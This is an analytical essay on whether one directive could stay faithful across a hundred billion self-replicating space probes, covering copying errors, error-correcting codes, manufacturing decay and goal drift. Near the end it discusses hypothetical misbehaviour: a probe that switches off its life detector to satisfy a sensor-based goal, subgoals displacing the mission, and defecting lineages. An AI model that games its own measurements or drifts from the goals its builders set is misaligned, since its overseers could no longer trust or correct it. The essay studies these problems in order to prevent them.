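# Can one directive govern a population of self-replicating space probes?

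## What would it mean for one directive to govern a population of self-replicating probes?

A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that would fly to another star, build copies of itself from material it found there, and send those copies on to further stars. Nobody has built one, but scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s, mostly in connection with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The idea is attractive because it saves money. Wiley (2011) points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that the civilisation launching the mission pays only for the first probes, since those probes and their copies build the rest.

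The same feature creates a problem of control. The builders can write a high-level instruction, here called the directive, into the first probe and require every later probe to carry it out and pass it on, but they cannot follow the probes to see whether this happens. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how quickly a civilisation could spread through the universe, suggested that a single decision-maker might set the programming of such probes and that it "could remain unchangeable". Some arguments for lock-in, where some important feature of the future becomes lastingly fixed, need something like this to be true. To judge whether it is, we first need to know what would count as one directive governing a hundred billion machines. The evidence on that point consists of design studies and arithmetic.

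### From von Neumann's constructor to a probe

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to reproduce. His scheme has a constructor, which can build any machine whose description it receives; a copier, which duplicates descriptions; and a controller, which runs the two in the right order. The description is a tape of coded instructions. The constructor reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Then the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine.

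The tape therefore has two uses, and the scheme needs both. A tape that described itself in full would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Copying the tape without interpreting it avoids this regress. The tape is also larger than the rest of the machine. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) summarises von Neumann's simplest worked example, in which the body fills a box of 80 by 400 cells on a grid and the tape is 150,000 cells long.

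Von Neumann allowed for one more part, also described on the tape, which does work other than reproduction. A fault in the description of the constructor or copier usually leaves a machine that cannot reproduce, so the fault is not passed on. But a machine can still reproduce with a fault in the description of the extra part, and every descendant then inherits it. A probe's directive has to stay the same, but it would be in this extra part, where faults can be inherited.

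Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann himself applied the scheme to starflight. They credit the first proposal in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib, who in 1974 imagined a sphere of reproducing machines growing outward from the home planet. Arbib asked almost at once, "What if they start to mutate?" The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous in the early 1980s. He argued that any advanced civilisation could build such probes, that the probes would by now have reached every part of the galaxy, and that their absence is evidence that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed this conclusion.

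Tipler's argument required only that a probe be possible, but Freitas tried to design one. He started from Project Daedalus, a British plan for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, and enlarged it to carry a 443-tonne package that he called the seed. The seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet. For 500 years its robots build more robots of the same kinds, until they form a factory of about 346,000 tonnes. Over the next 500 years the factory builds one new probe with a seed of its own. The design includes every element of von Neumann's machine. Mining, refining and assembly robots do the work of the constructor, computers act as the controller, and six memory stores each hold the whole description, about a terabyte. But von Neumann's machine found its parts ready-made, whereas Freitas's probe has to make them from rock and gas.

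### The directive and the local objectives

The factory has to process 3,860 kilograms of ore every second for five centuries. It must do this on a moon that nobody at home has seen, so no instruction written before launch could specify where to dig. Freitas therefore wanted computers at least ten times as complex as those of Daedalus, which already had to manage "varying the operational goals embedded in its own software". Such goals are local objectives, meaning aims that a probe adopts for its own place and time, such as securing ore or repairing itself. They have to change from star to star, while the directive stays the same.

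A probe can usually both reproduce and follow its directive, and it needs ore to do either. But if the directive protects inhabited worlds, and the only moon with enough molybdenum has microbes under its ice, the probe cannot reproduce without violating the directive.

Whether one directive governs the population depends on fidelity, meaning how closely each probe's conduct matches the directive. Damage is the most obvious way to lose fidelity, since radiation or a manufacturing fault can alter the stored directive or the machinery that reads it. Even if both are intact, the directive's meaning can shift, as when a probe that learns from experience comes to apply the word "inhabited" to fewer things than its builders did. Faithful probes can also come into conflict. Two may arrive at the same star and need the same moon, or each may mistake the other for a defector, a probe that no longer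 acts on the directive.

Selection then acts on whatever differences exist. If a probe skips a century-long search for life and starts mining straight away, its offspring leave a century earlier. If they inherit the shortcut, probes of that type will make up a growing share of the population. Freitas saw that imperfect copying allows natural selection, though he expected little selection in the first waves of exploration.

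### Three kinds of directive

How much harm these failures do depends on what the directive requires. The division below sorts directives by what a probe must know to comply. It does not come from the literature on probes.

Some directives are prohibitions, such as "leave inhabited worlds untouched", that each probe can check alone by surveying the system it is in. Freitas raised the open question of whether a probe should have a programmed response to discovering life, perhaps like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws forbidding robots to harm people. If a probe breaks such a prohibition, the harm is limited to the worlds that it and its descendants reach.

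A limit on a total, such as "never exceed a billion probes", is harder, because no probe can observe the total, and reports from across the galaxy would arrive tens of thousands of years out of date. A partial solution is to replace the limit on the total with limits each probe can check alone. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) modelled a mission in which every probe makes a fixed number of offspring, *m*, and reproduction stops after a fixed number of generations, *G*. Each probe needs to know only its own generation number and how many offspring it has made, and the total can never exceed 1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*G*. With three offspring each and eighteen generations after the first probe, that is about 580 million, which is under a billion. The scheme is rigid, because nothing replaces the descendants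 a lost probe would have had. A single probe that resets its generation counter can also found a lineage with no limit, which eventually breaks the directive for the whole population.

Other directives set a goal that requires the probes to work together, such as delivering a complete map of the galaxy to the home star. In Valdes and Freitas's model, each offspring receives its own region, divides it among its own offspring, and sends its report home through its chain of ancestors. A probe can follow the directive correctly and still contribute nothing if a relay several generations back has gone silent. The map might survive thousands of defectors if the designers provide spare relays, but without any, each break loses a whole region.

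### Two meanings of reliability

Calling a directive reliable can mean that most probes comply with it or that no probe ever defects. For a large population, these standards are very different.

Suppose the mission involves *N* replications, and each independently has a chance *p* of producing a defector. This chance must cover everything that can go wrong during the new probe's working life, including changes in the directive's meaning. The expected number of defectors is *Np*, and the chance of having none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very nearly e^(−*Np*) for small *p*.

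Wiley estimates that placing one probe at each star in the galaxy would take roughly 100 billion replications, so *N* is about 10^11. If the chance of failure *p* is one in a billion, about a hundred probes will defect and the rest will comply. That easily meets the first standard but almost certainly fails the second, since the chance of having no defector is e^(−100). To keep the chance of any defector below 1%, *Np* must be below about 0.01, so *p* must be below about 10^−13, or one failure in ten trillion replications.

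Assuming that probes fail independently is optimistic, because a single cause can make many copies fail in the same way at once, which is called a common-mode failure. If there is a 2% chance that the original design contains a flaw that will turn probes into defectors, the chance of a population without defectors cannot exceed 98%, however accurate the copying.

The expected number *Np* also counts only new failures. If offspring inherit faults, one early defector may have millions of defecting descendants. Inheritance does not affect the chance of having no defectors, because in that case there is no faulty parent to inherit from, but it greatly affects the share of probes that comply. A lineage, meaning a probe and its chain of ancestors back to the first launch, stays sound through *g* copying steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*g*, so the share of sound probes depends on how many generations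 separate the probes from the first launch.

### How many generations the mission needs

The size of the galaxy does not determine that number. Valdes and Freitas treated both the number of offspring per probe and the number of generations as "fixed by probe design", and designers have a wide range to choose from.

If probes hop only to a neighbouring star, say 5 light years away, a lineage needs some 20,000 steps to cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide. If instead every probe makes three offspring and sends them wherever there is room, the 23rd generation alone has 3^23 members, or about 94 billion, close to one for every star in the galaxy. Short hops could not sustain that growth, because all the nearby stars would soon have a probe. The early generations have to fly a long way, as in Valdes and Freitas's model, where the first offspring leave for widely separated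 regions.

If each parent makes more offspring, even fewer generations are needed. Freitas calculated that a seed left to grow for an extra 500 years would become a factory that could, in theory, build three probes every two years. In a thousand years it would build 1,500, and if each of its offspring did the same, four generations would be more than enough to cover the galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg took this to its limit by proposing to launch small replicators directly at every galaxy within reach. The power would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, built by dismantling Mercury. With replicators of 30 grams, even the most energy-intensive version would need only about six hours of the sun's output. Each replicator that arrived would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars of its galaxy almost simultaneously, so two or three generations would reach nearly every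 star. Armstrong and Sandberg recognized that this leaves less opportunity for drift than spreading by short jumps, which would take a culture through many more generations in which it could change.

The table gives the highest chance of failure per replication that each plan could tolerate over 10^11 replications in one galaxy, assuming that failures occur independently and offspring inherit them.

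| Plan | Generations to the most distant probes | For 99% of those probes to have a sound lineage | For a 99% chance of no defector anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops of 5 light years | 20,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Three offspring per probe | 23 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Direct launch | 3 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 10 trillion |

Fewer generations make it much easier to keep most probes faithful, but they don't help meet the stricter standard, because someone still has to build a hundred billion probes. Direct launch may raise that number, because dust destroys some probes on long, fast flights. For the fastest intergalactic flights, Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40 launches per galaxy so that one probe would arrive. Building so many probes at one site lets the builders inspect them before launch, but an undetected flaw at that site would reach every destination.

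The number of generations would also matter if copying had a natural limit. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth 2022) reports that some recent papers claim such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. If the limit were 100 generations, hopping probes would stop 500 light years from home, while the other two plans would never come near the limit.

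Even with only three generations of probes between stars, a good deal of copying happens at each stop. In Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, each batch of collectors powers the extraction of material for the next, in cycles of about five years, until Mercury is used up after 31 years. Freitas's seed has to grow to nearly 800 times its original mass, almost ten doublings, before it can start on its first offspring. A fault in one of these machines need not reach the next probe if they all work from the original memory stores. But if they copy from one another, there are more generations than flights.

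## Can the directive, and the machine that reads it, be copied without error?

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no cautious civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because copying errors would eventually let some of them escape any limit the builders had set. In Wiley's summary, a mutated probe might return and destroy its makers, or its descendants might keep reproducing until they turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. According to Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Sagan and Newman thought this could happen within 150 generations. Letters to *Physics Today* had raised a related worry in 1982. The newsletter Science Frontiers, in its summary of the letters, mentions that space radiation could alter a machine's programs and with them its objectives.

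Tipler had already addressed this danger in the 1980 paper that Sagan and Newman were answering. He accepted that probes could mutate but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and so design a probe whose mutated copies never work. Wiley adds that a simple checksum, a number computed from the stored text to reveal changes, might be enough.

Wiley also cites the reliability of ordinary computers. Their memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to restore billions of charges many times a second, and it almost never makes an undetected mistake. If present engineering can do this, Wiley argues, a civilisation that builds starships should do better. A later paper on how probes could gain speed from the gravity of stars, *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), accepts this argument.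 It calls it reasonable to assume that designers would protect probes about as well as evolution protects organisms, and possibly better.

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University, put forward a more technical version in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (2024). Ellery treats descent as a communications channel, in which a parent sends its description to its offspring and damage is the noise. Engineers already send messages through noisy channels with error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that the receiver can find and repair damaged bits. Ellery expects such codes to reduce copying errors as far as the designers like. Repairing a bit also takes little energy, since it only means flipping the bit, whereas a cell has to mend a molecule. The text has to survive only 23 generations, and designers can give extra protection to critical instructions,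 such as the number of offspring.

Ellery's paper is a one-page conference abstract that doesn't estimate how many errors would remain. He repeats the claim in 2025, citing another conference paper, *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* by Ellery and Eiben. Readers can still check the claim for the stored text, because the mathematics of error-correcting codes is well established and spacecraft have used these codes for decades. The evidence about copying the hardware is much weaker. It consists of one toy model, an analogy with living cells, and the opinions of engineers.

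### How codes find and repair damage

The simplest error-correcting code is repetition. A machine stores several copies of each bit and takes a majority vote, so with five copies it recovers the right value as long as no more than two have changed. If it then rewrites all five with the majority value, each generation starts from a clean text unless most copies of some bit changed between repairs. Without this rewriting, a text that has passed through 23 generations contains the errors of all 23.

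A checksum detects damage but doesn't repair it. The machine computes a short number from the whole text and compares it with the one the builders stored. If they differ, something has changed. An altered text can still pass by luck, and for a 32-bit checksum the chance is about one in four billion. If all hundred billion probes had a damaged directive, about 23 would pass. A 256-bit checksum reduces the chance to less than 10^−77, so none would.

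Freitas and Merkle describe how a checksum could serve as an activation key. If the checksum is wrong, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. If the checksum also covers the directive, a fault in the directive stops reproduction too, which would not happen in von Neumann's scheme.

Without such a check, the damage need not slow the probe down. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), a study of how probe populations might grow and prey on one another, considers probes that carry life to other worlds. A mutation could corrupt the organisms' stored genes while the probes spread as fast as before.

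Repetition uses a lot of memory, and other codes give the same protection with less. Voyager used a Reed–Solomon code together with another code. A Reed–Solomon code treats a block of data as the description of a curve and stores more points on the curve than are needed to determine it. For example, two points determine a straight line. If a machine stores four points on a line and one changes, the other three still lie on the line, so the machine can identify the wrong point and correct it. A common version for deep space stores 255 bytes for every 223 bytes of data and can correct errors in any 16 of the stored bytes.

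Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how far such savings can go. His noisy-channel theorem says that every channel has a capacity, meaning the share of the stored or transmitted bits that can carry data while the rest provide protection. At any rate below the capacity, sufficiently long messages can have as small a chance of error as one likes. If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the capacity is

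1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 10^−6, *H*(*p*) is about 0.00002. In principle, then, about 21,000 extra bits can protect a billion bits, whereas storing everything five times takes four billion extra. The theorem gives no method for constructing such a code, but the best modern codes come close to the limit, according to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years.

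A Reed–Solomon code that doubles the length of a text can restore half of the encoded symbols if the machine knows which ones are missing, but only a quarter if it has to find the errors itself. A participant in the online discussion *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* therefore overstates the protection in saying that more than half of a doubled text must be corrupt before anything is lost. The same participant expects that slightly deeper codes would prevent all errors until the end of the universe, but whether that is right depends on what causes the errors.

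### A billion bits in a hundred billion probes

Suppose the directive is a billion bits long, a hundred billion probes carry it, and each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between repairs. The population then has 10^20 bits to protect. If each probe stored the directive only once, about 10^14 of those bits would be wrong by the first repair.

With five copies, a bit goes wrong only if at least three of the five flip. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10 × (10^−6)^3, or 10^−17. That leaves about 1,000 wrong bits per interval across the population. With nine copies, at least five must flip, and the chance falls to about 126 × (10^−6)^5.

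| Copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong | Wrong bits in the whole population per repair interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 | 10^14 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^−12 | 300 million |
| 5 | 10^−17 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^−23 | 0.0035 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−28 | 0.00000001 |

Going from five copies to nine less than doubles the memory needed, but it makes errors about a hundred billion times rarer. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, so nine copies take up a little over a gigabyte, about a thousandth the size of the description in each memory store of Freitas's probe.

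With nine copies, the chance that a given probe has any wrong bits after an interval is about 10^−19, far below the 10^−13 needed to keep the population free of defectors. With five copies, the chance is 10^−8, which would be enough if the aim were only to keep most probes free of errors.

These figures are for one interval, and a mission would last for many. Forethought links to a calculation made for a reader who asked how much redundancy a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would need to keep the chance of error over a billion years below 1%. The calculation assumes that ordinary memory has an error rate of about 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, that each bit has five copies, and that the computer resets all five to the majority value once a day. On those assumptions, the expected number of wrong bits after a billion years is about 0.0001.

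An accident could still destroy the computer, so the calculation uses five sites, each holding all the data. If each site has a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and somebody replaces a destroyed site within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site is working at every moment. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

Wiley's argument from ordinary computers depends on error correction, because ordinary memory alone isn't nearly accurate enough. At the error rate in this calculation, a billion unprotected bits would suffer an error about every 67 days. Without repair, each bit would take about 180 years to reach the one-in-a-million chance of error I assumed above. Wiley gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years for probes to fill the galaxy. Even over 300 million years, with the full population present from the start, keeping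 nine copies and repairing them every 180 years would leave an expected 0.02 wrong bits. Repairing ten times as often would make that 10,000 times smaller.

The billion-year calculation assumes a functioning civilisation to supply power and replace worn-out hardware. A probe has no such support, and between stars it has only the spares it carries. It doesn't need five sites, though, because an accident that destroys a probe and every copy on board removes that probe from the mission without creating a defector.

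### What defeats the codes

All of these numbers depend on errors being independent. Forethought gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once, in which case no arrangement of the data inside it would help. Designers can deal with smaller bursts of damage by spreading neighbouring bits over many blocks, so that no block receives more errors than it can repair. But suppose that in each interval a probe has a one-in-a-billion chance of an event that corrupts everything it stores. Across the population, about a hundred probes per interval would then lose the directive, however many copies each one held.

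Most of those probes would probably stop working, because scrambled data fails a checksum. A fault would be more dangerous if it replaced every copy with the same wrong text and then computed a new checksum to match. This could happen if the repair program went wrong. The builders could guard against it with a digital signature, which a probe can verify but can't produce, because the builders keep the secret key at home. An altered directive would then have no valid signature, even if all the copies matched.

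The mechanism a probe uses to check the text can also fail. A damaged checker may accept any text. This does no harm until the text also changes, so nothing removes the faulty checker, and later generations can inherit it unnoticed. As a partial remedy, each probe could regularly test its checker on deliberately damaged texts and not reproduce if the checker accepts one. Using several checkers of different designs would also help.

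Von Neumann studied the general problem of computing reliably with unreliable parts. The basic method is to do each step of a computation on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. As Forethought explains, each addition of hardware cuts the error rate by a constant factor. The redundancy needed for a computation of *w* operations therefore grows only with the logarithm of *w*, so going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion only doubles it. The total work grows as *w* log *w*.

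But the parts that count the votes can fail as well. Von Neumann's solution was to replace every wire with a bundle of wires and every voter with many voters, so that no single one decides the result. Suppose each incoming wire is wrong with probability *x*, and each voter takes three wires and fails with probability *ε*. When both probabilities are small, each outgoing wire is wrong with a probability of about *ε* + 3*x*². If voters fail once in a thousand times and 1% of the incoming wires are wrong, then about 0.13% of the outgoing wires are wrong, and another round brings the share close to 0.1%, where it stays. But if voters fail more than one time in six, the bundle loses the signal however many voters there are.

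Accurate copying preserves any mistake in the original. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 after its main and backup navigation units, which ran the same software, failed on the same calculation within a tenth of a second of each other. Similarly, if the builders leave a loophole in the directive, the codes will preserve it in a hundred billion probes.

The codes also become much less reliable as the hardware gets worse. Suppose memory made in a later generation is a hundred times worse, so that the chance of a bit flipping between repairs rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Nine copies would then leave about 126 wrong bits per interval across the population, up from practically none. A text can therefore stay exact for many generations and then start to pick up errors because the machines that store it have got worse.

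### When machines build worse machines

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016), a researcher on ageing at Newcastle University, argues that an error catastrophe could explain why no alien probes have turned up in the asteroid belt. In an error catastrophe, each generation's faults make the next generation's copying worse until it stops. Machines cut, weigh, weld and screw with limited accuracy, and a machine that builds its own successor may produce one that works less accurately still. According to Kowald, this decline takes place "without a single bit being changed" in the instructions.

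The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including the proteins that ribosomes are themselves partly made of. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists worked out what happens when ribosomes' mistakes produce new ribosomes that make more mistakes. If the accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation is less accurate than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a steady level, much as it does in von Neumann's bundles of wires.

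Nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to model them in this way, so Kowald offers what he calls a toy model. A probe's functional status after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*,

where *q* is a quality parameter below 1. The time a probe takes to replicate is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d),

where *k* sets the overall speed and *S*_d is the status at which replication fails altogether. Kowald sets *q* at 0.95, so that each generation loses 5% of its function, and *S*_d at 0.1. He chooses *k* = 425, which gives an initial replication time of 500 years, similar to Freitas's. The probes hop 5 light years at a time, and each flight takes another 500 years.

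Replication slows from the start. By the 20th generation it takes about 1,600 years, and by the 40th about 15,000. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100. Replication stops about 225 light years from home, when the status falls below 0.1 at the 45th generation.

The limit depends heavily on the loss per generation, which Kowald has no measurement for. If the loss were 0.1% instead of Kowald's 5%, the probes would last about 2,300 generations and travel some 11,500 light years. To cross the galaxy in 20,000 hops, they would need a loss of no more than about 0.01%. But with three offspring per probe, 23 generations are enough, so even a 5% loss wouldn't stop the spread. The last probes would have about 31% of their original status and take some 2,000 years to replicate.

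Those last probes may be a bigger problem for the directive than the ones that stop. A probe that can't reproduce does little further harm, but one that works at a third of its original standard can still reproduce, and its instruments may no longer be good enough to tell whether a moon has life.

Copying at each stop could matter more. If machines lost 5% of their function at each of the nearly ten doublings of Freitas's seed, a lineage would fail at its fifth star.

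The toy model has no threshold, because any value of *q* below 1 eventually leads to collapse. Kowald recognizes this and says that a probe free of error catastrophe is possible in principle. Whether errors build up without limit depends on how much of a machine's error passes to the machines it builds. Suppose each generation of a cutting tool multiplies the error it inherited by a fixed factor and adds one micron of its own. If the factor is 0.5, the total never exceeds two microns. If the factor is 1.1, the total reaches about 700 microns after 45 generations, and the tool is useless.

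Engineers keep that share low by measuring. A probe that checks its parts against the wavelength of a particular kind of light has a standard that no parent can corrupt. Toolmakers have also produced tools more accurate than the ones they started with, for example by grinding three metal plates against each other in pairs until all three are flat. So a steady decline like the one in Kowald's model isn't inevitable.

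Ellery's reply to Kowald is only partly successful. Ellery says in his 2025 paper that error-correcting codes remove the danger of a cumulative error catastrophe, but codes protect bits, and the decline Kowald describes doesn't involve the bits. Ellery's better answer is that precision measurement and calibration could maintain the quality of manufacture, though he doesn't work out how accurate they would have to be or how a probe would build the measuring instruments.

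Those instruments matter because a fault can pass from machine to machine even when the description contains no error. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, who worked on the safety of molecular manufacturing, that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in the genes. A checksum on the description would never detect such a defect, so the probe has to test the arm itself.

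### Would the builders pay for accuracy?

Kowald's main argument is economic. He thinks builders could avoid the catastrophe but would have no reason to. Even without errors, his probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. He assumes intelligent beings live a few millennia at most, and expects them to care little about results they will never see. He also expects nearby stars to matter more to them, both for science and as outposts against attack.

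Higher accuracy takes more time because the probe has to reject more parts and build more machines to inspect them. If accuracy is very low, replication takes forever because nothing works, and if it is very high, the inspections slow everything down. Replication is fastest at an accuracy somewhere in between. Kowald argues that this accuracy lies below the threshold, and that sensible designers would choose a value in that region even if they raised it a little to reach more stars.

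This explains why some civilisations might build probes with a limited range, but Kowald needs it to explain why all of them would. His curve of replication time against accuracy is only a sketch, and the paper doesn't establish what level of accuracy makes replication fastest. Rejecting a bad part early might save more time than it takes, since a bad part can delay everything that depends on it. Wiley also suggests that a technological species may come to live as software, which would greatly weaken the argument from lifespans.

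Builders who want one directive to govern the galaxy already care about what happens thousands of generations from now, so they have a reason to insist on accurate copying that Kowald's builders lack. His remaining objection is that any lineage that skips the inspections will reproduce faster than those that keep them.

Kowald assumes that his probes will never question their mission and will follow their program for as long as they work. He therefore models how far they can spread, but not whether they stay faithful to the directive.

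### Can a probe make all of its own parts?

In July 2026 Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering, raised a more basic doubt about whether the machines could be copied at all. He writes in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) that the hardest part of the idea, mining local material and building a copy, usually gets a single sentence. Factories on Earth concentrate ore using gravity, water and air, which an asteroid lacks. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. The probe would also have to survive the journey, and the oldest working spacecraft are only about fifty years old.

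His central objection concerns closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. Marinko says a 1980 NASA study assumed closure of about 90 to 96%, with the remaining parts, which engineers call vitamins, coming from home. These are the hardest parts to make, such as computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation. If vitamins made up only 1% of the 443-tonne seed of Freitas's probe, a hundred billion copies would need more than 400 billion tonnes of them.

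Readers of Centauri Dreams, the website that published the essay, responded to some of these problems. Carbon for insulation is common in asteroids and comets. A probe could melt metal without a furnace lining by holding it in a magnetic field. One reader with experience in the industry thought the remaining problems with linings might take a decade or two to solve, but agreed that chips were much harder. Another pointed out that people started with stones and bones and worked up to machines that could make more accurate machines, and that a probe could do the same.

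Marinko accepted several of these points three days later, in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026). He agreed that carbon is plentiful, although a probe would still have to concentrate it. He also agreed that magnetic levitation works for melting metal, but said that extracting metal from its oxide still takes a hot, closed container with a lining. He had no better idea than his readers about chips. He also replied that people had a whole planet's ores, water and air to use as they progressed from stone tools to precision machines, and that nobody has counted how many steps a probe would need or what each would require. He is now trying to work this out for a complete design, so for the moment his case rests on professional judgement, as do most of the replies.

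One reader proposed a mother ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that can't reproduce. Marinko liked the idea but saw it as support for his own position, since the number of copies is the stock of vitamins divided by the amount each copy needs. If the vitamins for one probe weigh a kilogram, ten tonnes are enough for 10,000 probes. Such a fleet would be far easier to govern because the stock would limit its size. If the vitamins included the computers, the builders could also test, before the ship left home, every computer that would ever read the directive.

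Other readers objected that life has copied itself for billions of years without a designer. Marinko answered that life manages this because it tolerates a lot of error and loses most of its offspring, whereas a probe has to build a specific machine to a specific standard. If engineers gave up that requirement, he said, they would be starting a biosphere and could no longer predict what it would become. The same tolerance for error would also allow the directive to change.

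### The same text in different machines

Marinko and his critics agree that chips are the hardest parts to make, and chips also store the directive, check it and carry it out. A probe that couldn't make modern chips would need something simpler. Ellery and Eiben propose a self-replicating machine for the Moon that would make vacuum tubes from lunar materials. Since an ordinary computer built from tubes would be enormous, a 3D printer would turn the stored program into an analogue neural network, a circuit whose behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its parts.

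Ellery and Eiben list six safeguards against uncontrolled reproduction, among them error-correcting codes and fixed weights, which prevent the machine from learning. Some of the others rely on supplies that people on Earth or the Moon could withhold. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery therefore expects only the codes to carry over to an interstellar probe. Fixed weights are a problem even on the Moon, because no two printed circuits are exactly alike and each needs some adjustment before it behaves as intended. Allowing that adjustment could also let its behaviour drift. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary and do not resolve it.

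Error-correcting codes can't confirm that a new circuit matches the intended weights because, as Forethought notes, they work only on discrete values such as zeros and ones. The probe can store the weights exactly, but the strength of a physical connection can be off by any small amount. The best the probe can do is run each new circuit on stored test cases and compare the results with the right answers. This limits the error on those cases, but the builders have to hope that the circuit behaves as well in conditions nobody foresaw, such as those on an unfamiliar moon.

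Digital computers avoid this problem, but they still depend on instruments. Two probes could carry identical copies of a directive to leave inhabited worlds untouched. One has a good spectrometer and finds signs of microbes under the ice. The other has a spectrometer slightly worse than its parent's, finds nothing and starts to dig. Every checksum on the second probe is correct, and based on its own readings, it has followed its instructions exactly.

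Better instruments would have prevented that mistake, but not a shift in what a probe counts as "inhabited". Forethought makes the general point that error correction guarantees correct storage and execution but doesn't protect against changes that result from processing data correctly.

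## Does a directive keep its meaning in probes that learn and redesign their offspring?

A probe has to learn how the ground on its moon fractures, where the ore is and which of its methods fail there. This learning changes its behavior and may change how it applies the directive. Error-correcting codes don't prevent such changes, as Forethought concedes. Nobody has watched such a probe learn, so the evidence comes from logic, worked examples and experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

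Good reasoning alone can change a probe's conduct. Suppose an instrument gives a positive reading on 90% of moons with life and on 1% of moons without. The first probe assumes that one moon in ten has life, so after a positive reading it puts the chance of life at about 91%. Twenty generations later, a descendant has inherited the records of a thousand surveys that found nothing, and it reasonably assumes only one in a thousand. After the same reading, it puts the chance at about 8%. If the directive protects only moons that probably have life, the first probe leaves and its descendant digs, although both have calculated correctly.

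The builders could prevent this by writing a number into the directive, such as a ban on digging wherever the chance of life exceeds 1%. But a number doesn't help if the probe's definition of life changes.

### Where the goal is stored

Forethought thinks drift would be easier to prevent if designers could separate a system's goal from the rest of its cognition, for example by writing it as an explicit utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. One part of the probe's software would predict each plan's outcome, and another would use the formula to score it. If the probe learned that the ice on a moon cracks easily, its predictions would change but the formula would not. The builders could store the formula as ordinary text and protect it with codes.

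Human values seem to work differently. Forethought describes them as a combination of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and the values of a probe controlled by a trained neural network might be similar. The connections that make it avoid living worlds might also help it recognise minerals. Practice at finding ore would then also change how it avoids living worlds, and there would be no separate formula to check afterwards.

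Subgoals add to the danger. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a temporary subgoal can come to dominate an AI agent's overall task, so that each action looks sensible for the subgoal but contributes little to the task. A probe that spends five centuries securing ore could come to treat ore as the purpose of the mission.

Forethought considers it plausible that such drift would be very rare, but doesn't think anyone can be confident of that. Even a directive written as a separate formula could still change in meaning, because the probe has to connect words in the formula, such as "living", to its model of the world, and learning changes that model.

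### When the concepts themselves are replaced

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the most severe version of this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world consists of. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, and the agent adopts a better model without those things, the goal may no longer be well defined. In De Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. If the new model doesn't include atoms, the agent can't tell which states of the world satisfy the goal.

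One way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's goal by its sensor readings, which keep their meaning when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the world, and an agent may find it easier to manipulate a reading than to change the world. A probe whose goal was to keep its life detector silent could switch the detector off.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose *U* scores each state in the old model, and a map *φ* matches each state in the new model to the old state it most resembles. The agent can then score a new state *s* as *U*(*φ*(*s*)). Where the match is uncertain, *φ* gives probabilities for several old states, and the score is the average of their *U* values, weighted by those probabilities.

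To find a good map, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other. The program translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts what an action would do there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. It searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

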